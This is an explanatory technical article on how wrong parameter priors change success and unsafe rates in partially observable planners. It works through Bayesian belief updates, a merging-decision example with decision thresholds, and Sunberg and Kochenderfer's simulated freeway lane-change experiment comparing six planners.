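# Effects of misspecified parameter priors on safety in partially observable planning

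## Hidden parameters, assumed priors and the two rates

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Often it cannot observe some quantity that affects the outcome, so it needs a probability distribution over that quantity's possible values. The distribution it starts with is its prior. A prior is misspecified when it differs from the distribution that produces the values. This error can change how often the planner reaches its goal and how often something dangerous happens on the way.

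Suppose an automated car must move from the rightmost of four freeway lanes to the leftmost within one kilometre. Its sensors can measure the positions and speeds of the cars around it. Whether the driver behind it in the next lane will slow down or close the gap depends on that driver's temperament, which the car can only infer from how the other vehicle moves. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated this task and described each driver by eight numbers. One is the driver's preferred time gap to the car ahead, which is 1.0 second for an aggressive driver and 2.0 seconds for a timid one. Another is a politeness factor, the weight the driver gives to other people's acceleration when deciding to change lanes. These numbers are hidden parameters, meaning that they affect how the world behaves and stay fixed during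 a run, but the car never observes them directly.

### States, observations and belief

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has these parts:

- a set of states *S*, each a full description of the situation;
- a set of actions *A*, for the car small changes of speed, lane changes and braking;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
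- a set of observations *O* and their probabilities Z(o | s′, a), the chance of observing *o* when action *a* has led to *s′*;
- a reward function *R*, which scores what happens;
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over states given everything it has seen and done. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe the belief as the agent's subjective probability and show that it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent with a properly computed belief gains nothing by also remembering its history. A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

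After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into the new belief *b′*:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying it by the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

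The textbook problem Tiger, the running example in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022), illustrates the rule. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85. If an agent starts at 50% for each door and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 85%. Opening the right-hand door now would bring 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so listening again is better. A second sound from the left raises the belief to about 97%, and opening the same door is then worth about +6.7 points on average. The model treats listening like any other action, and the agent listens because a better belief leads to better choices later.

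The calculation assumes that the agent knows how accurate its hearing is and starts from the correct odds. Kaelbling and colleagues say explicitly that planning in their sense begins from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics".

### How a parameter enters the state

The tiger's position is itself a hidden parameter, since it stays put until the agent opens a door. The same device works for drivers. The state becomes a pair (x, θ), in which *x* holds the positions and speeds of all the cars and θ holds the parameters of the drivers. The initial belief must then cover both halves of the pair. If the two are independent at the start,

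b₀(x, θ) = p(x) · p(θ)

where p(θ) is the assumed prior. The prior over parameters is therefore one factor of the initial belief, and a wrong prior is a wrong initial belief.

The update becomes simpler, because θ does not change and the prediction step has nothing to do for it. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation the car also observes all positions and speeds exactly, which leaves only the drivers' parameters uncertain. For the drivers already in view, Bayes' rule reduces to

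b′(θ) ∝ T(x′ | x, a, θ) · b(θ)

Each candidate temperament gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the movement the car has just observed. If a driver keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds for some time, values near 1.0 second become less plausible.

The Bayes-adaptive formulation extends this idea from a few named parameters to the transition or observation probabilities themselves, which are unknown and which the planner treats as part of the hidden state. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, developed this for POMDPs. They start from a joint prior over the initial state, the transition function and the observation function, and represent the uncertainty about each set of probabilities by a list of counts. If the prior counts for two possible results of an action are 3 and 1, the planner expects the first result with probability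 3/4. If the second result then occurs and the planner sees it, the counts become 3 and 2 and the expectation drops to 3/5. The prior counts work like experience the agent never had, so large counts take many real observations to outweigh. When the state is hidden as well, the agent cannot be sure which count to raise, so it has to hold a belief over the counts too. The enlarged problem has infinitely many states, and Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, developed a sampling method because earlier methods were impractical for all but very small problems.

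### True distribution, assumed prior and belief

Three distributions over the same parameter are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls two of them the "prior". *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which describes families of tasks that differ only in a hidden parameter, uses the word for the distribution from which each new task draws its value. In Bayes-adaptive work, the prior is the distribution the agent assumes before it has observed anything. The two are the same when the agent's assumption is right, but they differ when its prior is misspecified, so they need separate names.

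The *true distribution* describes how a parameter varies across the population. On the simulated freeway, drivers' desired time gaps are uniformly distributed between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds. The *assumed prior* is the distribution chosen by whoever builds the planner, which might be uniform between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds, or between 0.5 and 2.5. The *belief* is the planner's current distribution over one driver's parameter. It starts at the assumed prior and changes with every observation, so after some seconds behind that driver it may resemble neither the assumed prior nor the true distribution.

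Even a correct prior does not reveal the actual parameter value for the driver in the next lane, say 1.1 seconds. A badly misspecified prior can also happen to suit the drivers in one run. One good or bad outcome is therefore weak evidence about a prior. A fair test needs to measure the shares of good and bad outcomes over many runs, with parameters drawn from the true distribution.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer call uncertainty *epistemic* if learning can reduce it and *aleatory* if no knowledge can. Uncertainty about a driver's preferred gap is epistemic, since watching the driver reduces it. Their simulation also adds a new small random disturbance to each driver's acceleration at every time step. This uncertainty is aleatory because watching the driver doesn't help predict the next disturbance.

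The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. A planner could treat temperament as aleatory by assuming that every driver receives a new one at each step. It may then have exactly the right population distribution and still never learn that the driver beside it is patient. The line can also shift over time. A driver's temperament is a matter of chance for the planner until the car comes into view, and then becomes something the planner can learn about.

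### Success rate and unsafe rate

Engineers sometimes define safety as a guarantee that no sequence of events can lead to a dangerous state. Sunberg and Kochenderfer reject that standard for traffic because another driver who intends to cause a collision usually can. The alternative is to make dangerous states unlikely, which requires counting how often they occur.

The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal within the limit, which in the lane-change study means reaching the leftmost lane within 1,000 metres. The *unsafe rate* is the share of runs with at least one unsafe event, and the safety rate is its complement. The study counts an event as unsafe if any vehicle, automated or human-driven, brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or travels slower than 15 metres per second. The definition omits collisions because the simulation rules them out. The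 driver models always brake in time, and the planner is not allowed to choose an action that leads to a crash. Hard braking is a proxy for the accidents that might have happened on a real road. An unsafe rate of 10% therefore means that in one run in ten at least one vehicle braked too hard or drove too slowly, which is much less serious than a crash.

The two rates measure different things. A run can be safe but unsuccessful if the car waits for a very large gap and stays in the right-hand lane for the whole kilometre. It can also be successful but unsafe, as when a car reaches the left lane with distance to spare by pushing into a short gap and forcing the driver behind it to brake hard. The two rates together don't determine what share of runs were both successful and safe. With a success rate of 90% and an unsafe rate of 10%, that share could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

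A planner, however, maximises a single number, so designers usually combine the objectives in a weighted sum. Sunberg and Kochenderfer give 1 point for reaching the target lane in time and subtract λ points at each step for hard braking by any vehicle, and another λ for any vehicle that is too slow. Ignoring discounting, a bolder manoeuvre is worth its risk when the gain in the probability of success exceeds λ times the expected number of extra penalties. A manoeuvre that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points is therefore worthwhile at λ = 4 only if it adds fewer than 0.05 expected penalties, while at λ = 0.5 it could add up to 0.4.

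The reward does not match the two rates exactly. A run with three separate hard-braking steps incurs three penalties but counts only once in the unsafe rate. A planner can therefore maximize its reward and still have a slightly worse unsafe rate than some other policy.

The right λ cannot be calculated from the model, because it expresses how much delay people will accept for more safety. Researchers can instead run the planner with several weights and plot the resulting pairs of rates. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Suppose three policies have success and unsafe rates of 80% and 10%, 90% and 20%, and 75% and 15%. The third is worse than the first on both rates, so it is not Pareto-optimal. The choice between the first two depends on λ. If one planner's front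 is better than another's at most or all weights, it is the better planner whatever λ one prefers. The plotted fronts are approximate because problems of this size cannot be solved exactly, and a weighted sum can also miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

A study of priors therefore needs both rates. A new prior may halve the unsafe rate by making the car abandon the lane change, which a larger λ could also do.

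### How a tree-search planner chooses an action

Computing the best action for every possible belief in advance is feasible only for small problems. Online planners instead plan from the current belief, act, observe and then plan again. The number of possible futures still grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. With ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 100 million possible histories after four steps.

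Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes as widely adopted, uses sampling to make the search manageable. It grows a tree of possible futures from simulated runs. In the car example, the planner starts each simulation by drawing a complete state from its belief, including a temperament for every driver in view, such as impatient for the one behind and relaxed for the one ahead. Those temperaments stay fixed for the whole simulation. The planner tries an action, and a simulator computes how drivers with those temperaments would respond and what the car would then observe. The planner chooses its next action based on that simulated observation and continues down the tree in the same way. When it reaches a future it has not visited before, it adds a node to the tree and finishes the simulation with a rollout, in which a simple default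 policy chooses the remaining actions. The planner then uses the total reward to update the average score of every action along the path.

Early simulations have to try everything, while later ones should concentrate on what looks promising. To balance the two, the planner picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

Here *h* is the history of simulated actions and observations, Q is the average score of action *a* after *h*, N(h) is the number of visits to *h*, and N(h, a) is the number of times the planner has tried *a* after *h*. The constant *c* sets how much weight rarely tried actions receive. When the planner runs out of time or simulations, it carries out the action with the best average score at the root of the tree. The planner in the lane-change study ran 1,000 simulations per decision.

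After each real action, the planner receives a real observation and updates its belief. Most such planners store the belief as a collection of particles, each a sampled guess at the hidden state. The simplest update simulates each particle forward and keeps those that reproduce the actual observation. Because speeds and positions are continuous, no particle ever matches exactly, so the car instead weights each particle by how closely its predicted speed agrees with the measured one.

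Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) showed in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* that continuous observations can leave each simulated future in the search tree with a single particle. The search then plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so it places no value on gathering information. Their algorithm POMCPOW, which they later used for freeway driving, keeps several weighted particles at each point in the tree to preserve uncertainty in the simulated futures.

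The planner's chosen action is an approximation even when the prior is correct. It depends on the number of simulations and, as *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) stresses, on the default policy that scores unexplored futures. It also depends on which drivers the planner simulates. The planner draws every simulated driver already in view from its belief, and at the start of a run, before the car has observed anyone driving, the belief about their temperaments is the assumed prior.

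## How a wrong prior leads to an unsafe action

If the assumed prior gives timid drivers too much probability, too many of the planner's simulated drivers make room for the car, and merging into a short gap scores higher on average than it should. Whether the car then acts dangerously depends on the kind of error and on what the car observes before it has to commit.

### Kinds of misspecification

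A prior over one parameter can have the wrong centre, spread or support. A prior over several parameters can also have the wrong correlation between them. The driver parameters in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway simulation provide an example of each.

A prior's *centre* is wrong when its average differs from the true average. Suppose a designer collects data on a quiet Sunday morning and concludes that drivers want an average time gap of 1.8 seconds, when the true average is 1.5. In the simulation's car-following model, the distance a driver wants to keep at a steady speed is a fixed minimum plus the time gap multiplied by the speed. At 30 metres per second, the 0.3-second error makes the planner expect drivers to want 9 metres more space than they do.

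A prior has the wrong *spread* when its average is right but its probability is too concentrated or too dispersed around that average. The true time gaps are uniform between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, so 20% of drivers want a gap of less than 1.2 seconds. A prior that peaks at 1.5 seconds and falls linearly to zero at 1.0 and 2.0 seconds assigns these drivers a probability of only 8%. The planner then simulates fewer than half as many close followers as it will encounter.

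The *support* is wrong when the prior rules out values that occur or admits values that don't. A prior that is uniform between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds gives zero probability to 60% of the drivers on the simulated road. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the planner can never learn the right value for a driver who keeps 1.1 seconds. The particle filter in the freeway study has the same limit because it starts with up to 5,000 guesses at each driver's parameters and then only reweights and copies them. Admitting values that don't occur is easier to correct. A prior that is uniform between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds puts half its probability on values that no driver has, but it still includes the true value, which can gain probability with more observations.

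A prior can give each parameter the right distribution but get the *correlation* between parameters wrong. If a driver's eight parameters are independent, the chance that the driver is in the most aggressive fifth on all of them is 0.2⁸, about one in 390,000. If a single underlying aggressiveness fixes all eight, the chance is one in five. A planner that wrongly assumes independence will simulate each trait in the right proportion but will rarely simulate a driver who is fast, follows closely and is impolite. When the parameters are correlated, a driver's speed is also good evidence of how that driver will react to a merging car. A planner that assumes this correlation where none exists will take a driver's low speed as evidence of politeness.

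Real errors often mix these kinds. Sunberg and Kochenderfer isolate correlation with a copula, which changes how parameters depend on each other without changing each one's own distribution. Their other robustness test stretches or shrinks the true range around a fixed midpoint, which changes both spread and support.

### Wrong priors and wrong models

Even with a perfect prior, the planner's transition or observation model can be wrong. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call their model of the other drivers the main weakness of their study, partly because it leaves out changes in drivers' intentions. If a driver suddenly speeds up to reach an exit, the model may predict the wrong behavior even with the right values for that driver's eight parameters.

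The planner uses the prior once but the models at every step, so a wrong model adds a new error to each update.

The odds that a driver is cooperative are the probability of "cooperative" divided by the probability of "aggressive". Each independent observation multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the observation is from a cooperative driver than from an aggressive one. Suppose 60% of drivers are cooperative, which gives odds of 1.5, but the planner assumes 90%, which gives odds of 9. The planner's odds start six times too high, and if its likelihood ratios are correct, they are still six times too high after ten observations. Now suppose the prior is correct, but the planner's model makes slowing 4.5 times as likely from a cooperative driver as from an aggressive one, when the true ratio is 1.8. The planner's odds are 2.5 times too high after the driver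 slows once, and almost 16 times too high after the driver slows on three separate occasions.

A prior that is wrong by a constant factor of six matters less as evidence accumulates, though the car may have to act before it has enough evidence to correct the error. If the model itself is wrong, more evidence can make the belief less accurate.

Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, prove a general version of this contrast. They measure the distance between the planner's belief and the correct belief by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If *d* is the expected distance after *t* updates, then

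d(t + 1) ≤ K · d(t) + ε

where K depends on the true system and ε is the error that a wrong model can add at each update. With a correct model ε is zero. If K is 0.5 and the initial distance is 1, a wrong prior accounts for a distance of at most about 0.03 after five updates. With ε at 0.1, the bound levels off at 0.2 however long the run lasts. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) derives a similar pattern for wrong transition probabilities: every action adds its own error to the belief, and the most recent actions contribute most because older contributions shrink geometrically.

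The reassuring half of this result does not carry over to a driver's temperament. A wrong prior fades in this way only if K is below 1, and one of the formulas that Demirci and colleagues give for it is

K = (1 − δ₁)(3 − 2δ₂)

Here δ₁ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the system starts from two different states, and δ₂ does the same for observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. K is small when the effect of the starting state fades quickly. The effect of a hidden parameter that never changes does not fade. For example, an aggressive driver and a cooperative one cannot end up in the same full state, because temperament is part of the state. So δ₁ is 0 and K is at least 1. The theorem then does not guarantee that the error shrinks, and any correction has to come from observing the driver's behavior.

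### A merging decision worked through

Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a driver who is either cooperative or aggressive. Merging in front of a cooperative driver succeeds and gives a reward of 1. Merging in front of an aggressive driver is an unsafe event and gives a reward of −4. Giving up gives a reward of 0. Before it chooses, the car observes whether the driver slows down, which a cooperative driver does with probability 0.9 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2. The true share of cooperative drivers is 0.6, but the planner uses an assumed share *p*. Its other parameters are correct.

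After watching the driver, the planner believes with probability *q* that the driver is cooperative. The expected value of merging is then *q* − 4(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 0.8.

With the correct prior, if the driver slows, the belief rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or about 0.87, and the car merges. If the driver does not slow, the belief falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 0.16, and the car gives up. Over many runs, the car merges successfully 54% of the time and unsafely 8% of the time, so the mean reward is 0.54 − 4 × 0.08 = 0.22.

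Now suppose the assumed share is 0.98 and the driver does not slow. The error passes through these stages:

1. The prior gives "cooperative" a probability of 0.98, when the true share is 0.6.
2. The belief after the observation falls only to 0.86. The correct value is 0.16.
3. The planner predicts that merging will earn about 0.30 on average. The true average in this situation is −3.21.
4. Since 0.30 is better than nothing, the car merges.
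5. The car also merges whenever the driver does slow, so it merges in every run, and 40% of runs are unsafe. The planner's own forecast of the unsafe rate is 2%.

Nothing goes wrong in the calculation itself. The planner applies Bayes' rule correctly and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

To find where the behaviour changes, compare the predicted values of the three plans that can be best:

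- always merge: p − 4(1 − p)
- merge only if the driver slows: 0.9p − 4 × 0.2(1 − p)
- never merge: 0

The last two are equal when 0.9p = 0.8(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. The first two are equal when 0.1p = 3.2(1 − p), which gives p = 3.2/3.3, or about 0.97. The assumed share decides which plan the car follows, and the true share of 0.6 decides how well that plan works:

| Assumed cooperative share | Plan | Success rate | Unsafe rate | Mean reward |
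|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.97 | Always merge | 60% | 40% | −1.00 |
| 0.47 to 0.97 | Merge only if the driver slows | 54% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Below 0.47 | Never merge | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Doctors face a decision with the same structure. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and follow the result in between. Merging corresponds to treatment, a cooperative driver to a patient who has the disease, and slowing to a positive test. With the merging example's numbers, the general formulas in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) give the same thresholds, 0.47 and 0.97.

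As de Rooij and colleagues explain, a test has no effect on treatment when the prior probability lies outside the two thresholds, because neither result can move the probability across the level at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The same is true of the car that assumes a 0.98 share of cooperative drivers. The other driver's refusal to slow is strong evidence of aggression and lowers the odds of cooperation by a factor of eight, but the prior is so high that the car's belief in cooperation stays above 0.8.

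### Large errors without effect and small errors with large effects

With an assumed share of 0.95, the car behaves exactly as it would with the correct prior, even though the true share is 0.6. Raising the assumed share to 0.98 increases the unsafe rate from 8% to 40%. At the lower threshold, reducing it from 0.48 to 0.46 cuts the success rate from 54% to zero. One can therefore tell little about an error's effect from its size without knowing where the thresholds are.

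The same holds for POMDPs with a finite number of states, actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues show that over a fixed number of steps, the expected value of any one plan is a linear function of the belief. The best achievable value is the maximum of these functions, so the possible beliefs divide into regions, each with one best plan. An error that leaves the belief in the same region doesn't change the best plan, so it doesn't reduce the expected value.

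*Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) uses this fact to study planners that simplify their beliefs to save computing time. It calls the plans that such an error could make the agent adopt by mistake the *switch set*. *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) builds its bounds from the loss caused by a single switch:

loss = b · (α − α′)

Here *b* is the correct belief, and α and α′ list the values of the right and mistaken plans in each state. For the merging car, *b* is (0.6, 0.4). Merging only after the driver slows is worth 0.9 with a cooperative driver and −0.8 with an aggressive one, while always merging is worth 1 and −4. The loss is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.22. This calculation does not use the assumed share, so once the car has switched to always merging, assuming 0.98 causes the same loss as assuming 0.9999.

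The paper also finds that its bounds become tighter as the simplified belief keeps more of the correlations between variables. The paper is about approximation, but a prior that wrongly treats a driver's traits as independent also leaves out correlations.

A small error near a threshold can change the success and unsafe rates a great deal while reducing reward only slightly. Suppose the true share were 0.96 and the planner assumed 0.98. The car would always merge, although it should wait for the driver to slow. Its mean reward would fall by only 0.03, because the two plans are almost equally good near the threshold. The success rate would rise from about 86% to 96%, but the unsafe rate would rise fivefold, from 0.8% to 4%. A bound on lost reward is therefore limited as a guarantee of safety. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), for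 example, bounds the loss of expected reward by the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. That distance is only 0.02 here, and a planner can stay well within such a bound even when its unsafe rate rises fivefold.

The sudden jumps in the example also depend on the simplification that the driver either slows or does not. Mungan makes this point about medicine in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*: threshold models treat a test as positive or negative, but many tests give graded results, and the best cut-off then varies with the prior probability. A real car can likewise measure how hard a driver brakes. It should merge when the prior odds that the driver is cooperative, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, exceed 4. With the correct share of 0.6, the braking must be at least 2.7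 times as likely from a cooperative driver as from an aggressive one. With an assumed share of 0.7, a ratio of 1.7 is enough. With 0.9, the required ratio is 0.44, so the car merges even after braking that is twice as likely from an aggressive driver. As the prior becomes more optimistic, the car merges on weaker evidence and the unsafe rate climbs gradually. With a graded signal, there may be no wide range of harmless errors, although a small error still reduces reward only slightly.

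### What optimism and pessimism cost

A planner is optimistic if it assumes too many drivers are cooperative and pessimistic if it assumes too few. In the merging example, the mean reward falls from 0.22 to −1.00 when the planner is optimistic enough to cross the upper threshold, but only to zero when it is pessimistic enough to cross the lower one.

The optimistic car acts differently from the correct one only in the 38% of runs in which the driver does not slow. It merges in these runs and loses 3.21 on average. The pessimistic car acts differently only in the 62% of runs in which the driver slows, where it gives up merges that would have earned about 0.35 on average. With these numbers, a designer who cannot avoid a large error should prefer a pessimistic one.

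A lower penalty reverses that preference. If the penalty for merging with an aggressive driver is 0.5 instead of 4, the car needs less confidence to merge, and the thresholds drop to 0.10 and 0.80. Each plan has the same success and unsafe rates as before, but the mean rewards are now 0.40 for always merging, 0.50 for merging only after the driver slows, and 0 for never merging. Optimism therefore lowers the mean reward by 0.10, and pessimism lowers it by 0.50. Crossing the upper threshold still raises the unsafe rate from 8% to 40%, but the lower penalty gives those unsafe events less weight relative to lost successes.

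The penalty also affects how easily a given error does harm, because it moves the thresholds. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds that another research team estimated for treating tuberculosis in patients with HIV, with the same diagnostic test available in each case. For a stable hospital patient, testing is the right choice when the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, for whom a delay is more dangerous, the range is 0.08% to 23%. A doctor who estimates the probability at 30% when it is really 10% would still correctly test the stable patient, but would wrongly treat the unstable one without a test.

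For a penalty *c*, always merging earns 0.6 − 0.4c, merging only after the driver slows earns 0.54 − 0.08c, and never merging earns 0. Merging only after the driver slows is the best plan for the true share as long as *c* is between about 0.19 and 6.75. Within that range, optimism loses 0.32c − 0.06 by always merging, and pessimism loses 0.54 − 0.08c by never merging. Both lose 0.42 at c = 1.5, and optimism loses more than pessimism only above that penalty. Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran their freeway planner with penalty weights from 0.5 to 8, which include values on both sides of 1.5.

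## The freeway lane-change experiment

The merging example has one driver, one observation and one decision. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation, the car shares the road with several drivers, makes a new decision every 0.75 seconds and has to change lanes three times within 1,000 metres. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, had used the same kind of road to estimate how much a planner gains by inferring other drivers' temperaments. Sunberg (2018) continued the work in a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Safety and efficiency in autonomous vehicles through planning with uncertainty*, and reported that modelling those temperaments as hidden quantities significantly improved on treating them as random outcomes. The 2017 paper always draws drivers from the ranges the planner expects, while the 2020 preprint adds tests in which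 the planner's prior has the wrong range or correlation.

### The road and the driver models

A "normal" driver in the simulation prefers a speed of 33.3 metres per second. At that speed, the car covers a kilometre in 30 seconds and makes about 40 decisions. Three lane changes take at least 4.5 seconds and about 150 metres, so the car can spend most of the kilometre looking for gaps.

The road holds up to ten vehicles. When there is room for another, the simulation draws a new driver from the true distribution and places the new vehicle behind the automated car if it is faster and ahead if it is slower. The automated car therefore keeps encountering new drivers, and its belief about each one starts from the assumed prior.

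Two formulas control the other drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets each driver's acceleration:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (g* / g)²]

g* = g₀ + T · v + v · Δv / (2√(ab))

Here *v* is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, *g* the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the driver is closing that gap. The desired gap g* is the sum of a minimum distance g₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and extra room for slowing down when the driver is catching up. On an empty road the driver accelerates at up to *a* and eases off near the desired speed, and δ sets how sharply. As the actual gap shrinks below the desired one, the last term grows quickly and the driver brakes. The parameter *b* is the driver's comfortable deceleration.

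Lane changes follow a second model, MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". The driver compares the accelerations that IDM predicts with and without the change. The car that would end up behind must not have to brake harder than a safe limit, and the following condition must hold:

own gain + p · (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

The gains are changes in acceleration, and *p* is the politeness factor. Suppose a driver would gain 0.5 metres per second squared by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 0.6 and the old follower would gain 0.2. An aggressive driver, with *p* at zero, counts only the 0.5 and changes lanes. A timid driver, with *p* at one, adds all three changes and gets 0.1. This is below the timid threshold of 0.2, so the driver stays in the lane.

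The two models together have eight hidden parameters per driver:

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable deceleration (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe braking limit for the new follower (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
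| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Sunberg and Kochenderfer took the values from earlier traffic research by Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, and adjusted some slightly to put the normal driver exactly halfway between the extremes. In the main experiments, each parameter's true distribution is uniform between the timid and aggressive values.

According to the formulas, whether an aggressive driver is more dangerous to merge in front of than a timid one depends on the driver's speed. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second and moves in front of a driver going at the same speed. With δ at its usual value of 4, a timid driver brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, which counts as an unsafe event, if the gap is below about 23 metres. The limit is 21 metres for a normal driver and only 15 for an aggressive one, who accepts a smaller gap. If each driver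 instead arrives at their own desired speed, the limits become 46 metres for the timid driver, 80 for the normal one and 106 for the aggressive one, who is closing in much faster.

The car can measure how fast other vehicles are going. A prior with too many aggressive drivers would therefore make it predict that more fast vehicles will arrive, but also that a driver whose speed it has already measured will brake more gently. In the merging example, assuming more aggressive drivers was always the pessimistic choice, but on this freeway it isn't clear whether a pessimistic prior should assume more of them or fewer.

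### The particle filter and the six planners

Three of the six planners learn about each driver by watching, two keep a fixed assumption about drivers, and one is told the true values of the hidden parameters. All six use the same basic tree search, so differences in performance come mainly from how they treat these parameters. The search looks up to 40 steps, or 30 seconds, ahead. For each action, it keeps at most 4.5 · N^0.1 different outcomes after N visits, which is about seven after 100 visits and nine after 1,000.

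| Planner | What it assumes about each driver now | What it assumes about later steps |
|---|---|---|
| All-normal | The driver has the normal values | Nothing remains to be learned |
| Naive MDP | The values are a random draw from the true distribution | The driver gets a new draw at every step |
| Mean-state | The values equal the average of the current belief | Nothing remains to be learned |
| QMDP | The values follow the current belief | All uncertainty disappears after one step |
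| POMCPOW | The values follow the current belief | Further observations reduce the uncertainty |
| Omniscient | The values are the true ones | Nothing remains to be learned |

The mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW get their beliefs from a particle filter, which runs separately for each driver in view. In the full version, each of the 5,000 particles contains a guess for all eight driver parameters. At every step, the filter draws new particles in proportion to the old weights and simulates each one forward with random noise. A particle's weight decreases linearly with the error in its predicted speed and reaches zero at a fixed cutoff. If the particle also predicts the wrong lane, the filter multiplies its weight by 0.05. A simpler version uses 2,000 particles and assumes that a single number, aggressiveness, determines all eight parameters, so each particle contains only that number.

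The filter in the 2017 paper used a bell-shaped weight that never reaches zero, and it added noise to a tenth of the new particles to keep them from becoming too similar. The noise could move a few particles slightly beyond the assumed range. The description of the 2020 filter doesn't mention added noise, so the belief never includes the true parameters of a driver outside that range.

Replacing a belief with its average can hide danger. Suppose the filter gives equal probability to a fully timid driver and a fully aggressive one, both travelling at 25 metres per second. Their average is exactly the normal driver, who would accept a merge at the same speed into a 22-metre gap while braking at 3.6 metres per second squared. The mean-state planner therefore predicts no unsafe event. But a timid driver would brake at 4.5, which counts as unsafe. QMDP simulates both drivers, so it predicts a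 50% chance of hard braking.

QMDP gets its name from the values Q_MDP(s, a) that action *a* would have in state *s* if everything were visible. It chooses the action with the highest average of these values over the belief:

action = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

QMDP computes each value as if the state were known, so it never gives up reward to gain information. For example, it would not edge towards a gap just to test how the driver behind responds. POMCPOW can choose such an action because uncertainty about the drivers lasts longer in its simulated futures.

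The all-normal planner can also be viewed as having an extremely narrow prior. It puts all its probability on the midpoint, so Bayes' rule can never shift that probability elsewhere. Its results are therefore evidence about what happens when the prior's support is far too small.

### Results with the correct prior

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner 5,000 times at each of five penalty weights, λ = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They repeated this for three populations of drivers, whose parameters were independent, fully correlated or partly correlated.

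The all-normal planner reached the left lane in a large share of runs but caused many unsafe events. The naive MDP, which cannot learn from observation, was much safer, but its success rate never exceeded 80%. The omniscient planner did at least as well as every other planner. POMCPOW came closer to it than the all-normal planner or the naive MDP did, typically halving their unsafe rate or raising their success rate by 50%.

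The mean-state planner usually did better than the baselines but was still overconfident, with a high success rate and too many unsafe runs. QMDP improved on the mean-state planner. POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some cases, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer say is because the car observes the drivers anyway and does not have to take actions that lower its reward to learn about them.

The benefit of using more elaborate planners depended on the correlation between parameters. With independent parameters, QMDP did significantly better than the mean-state planner, and POMCPOW did significantly better than QMDP. With fully correlated parameters, the three planners did not differ significantly, and all nearly matched the omniscient planner.

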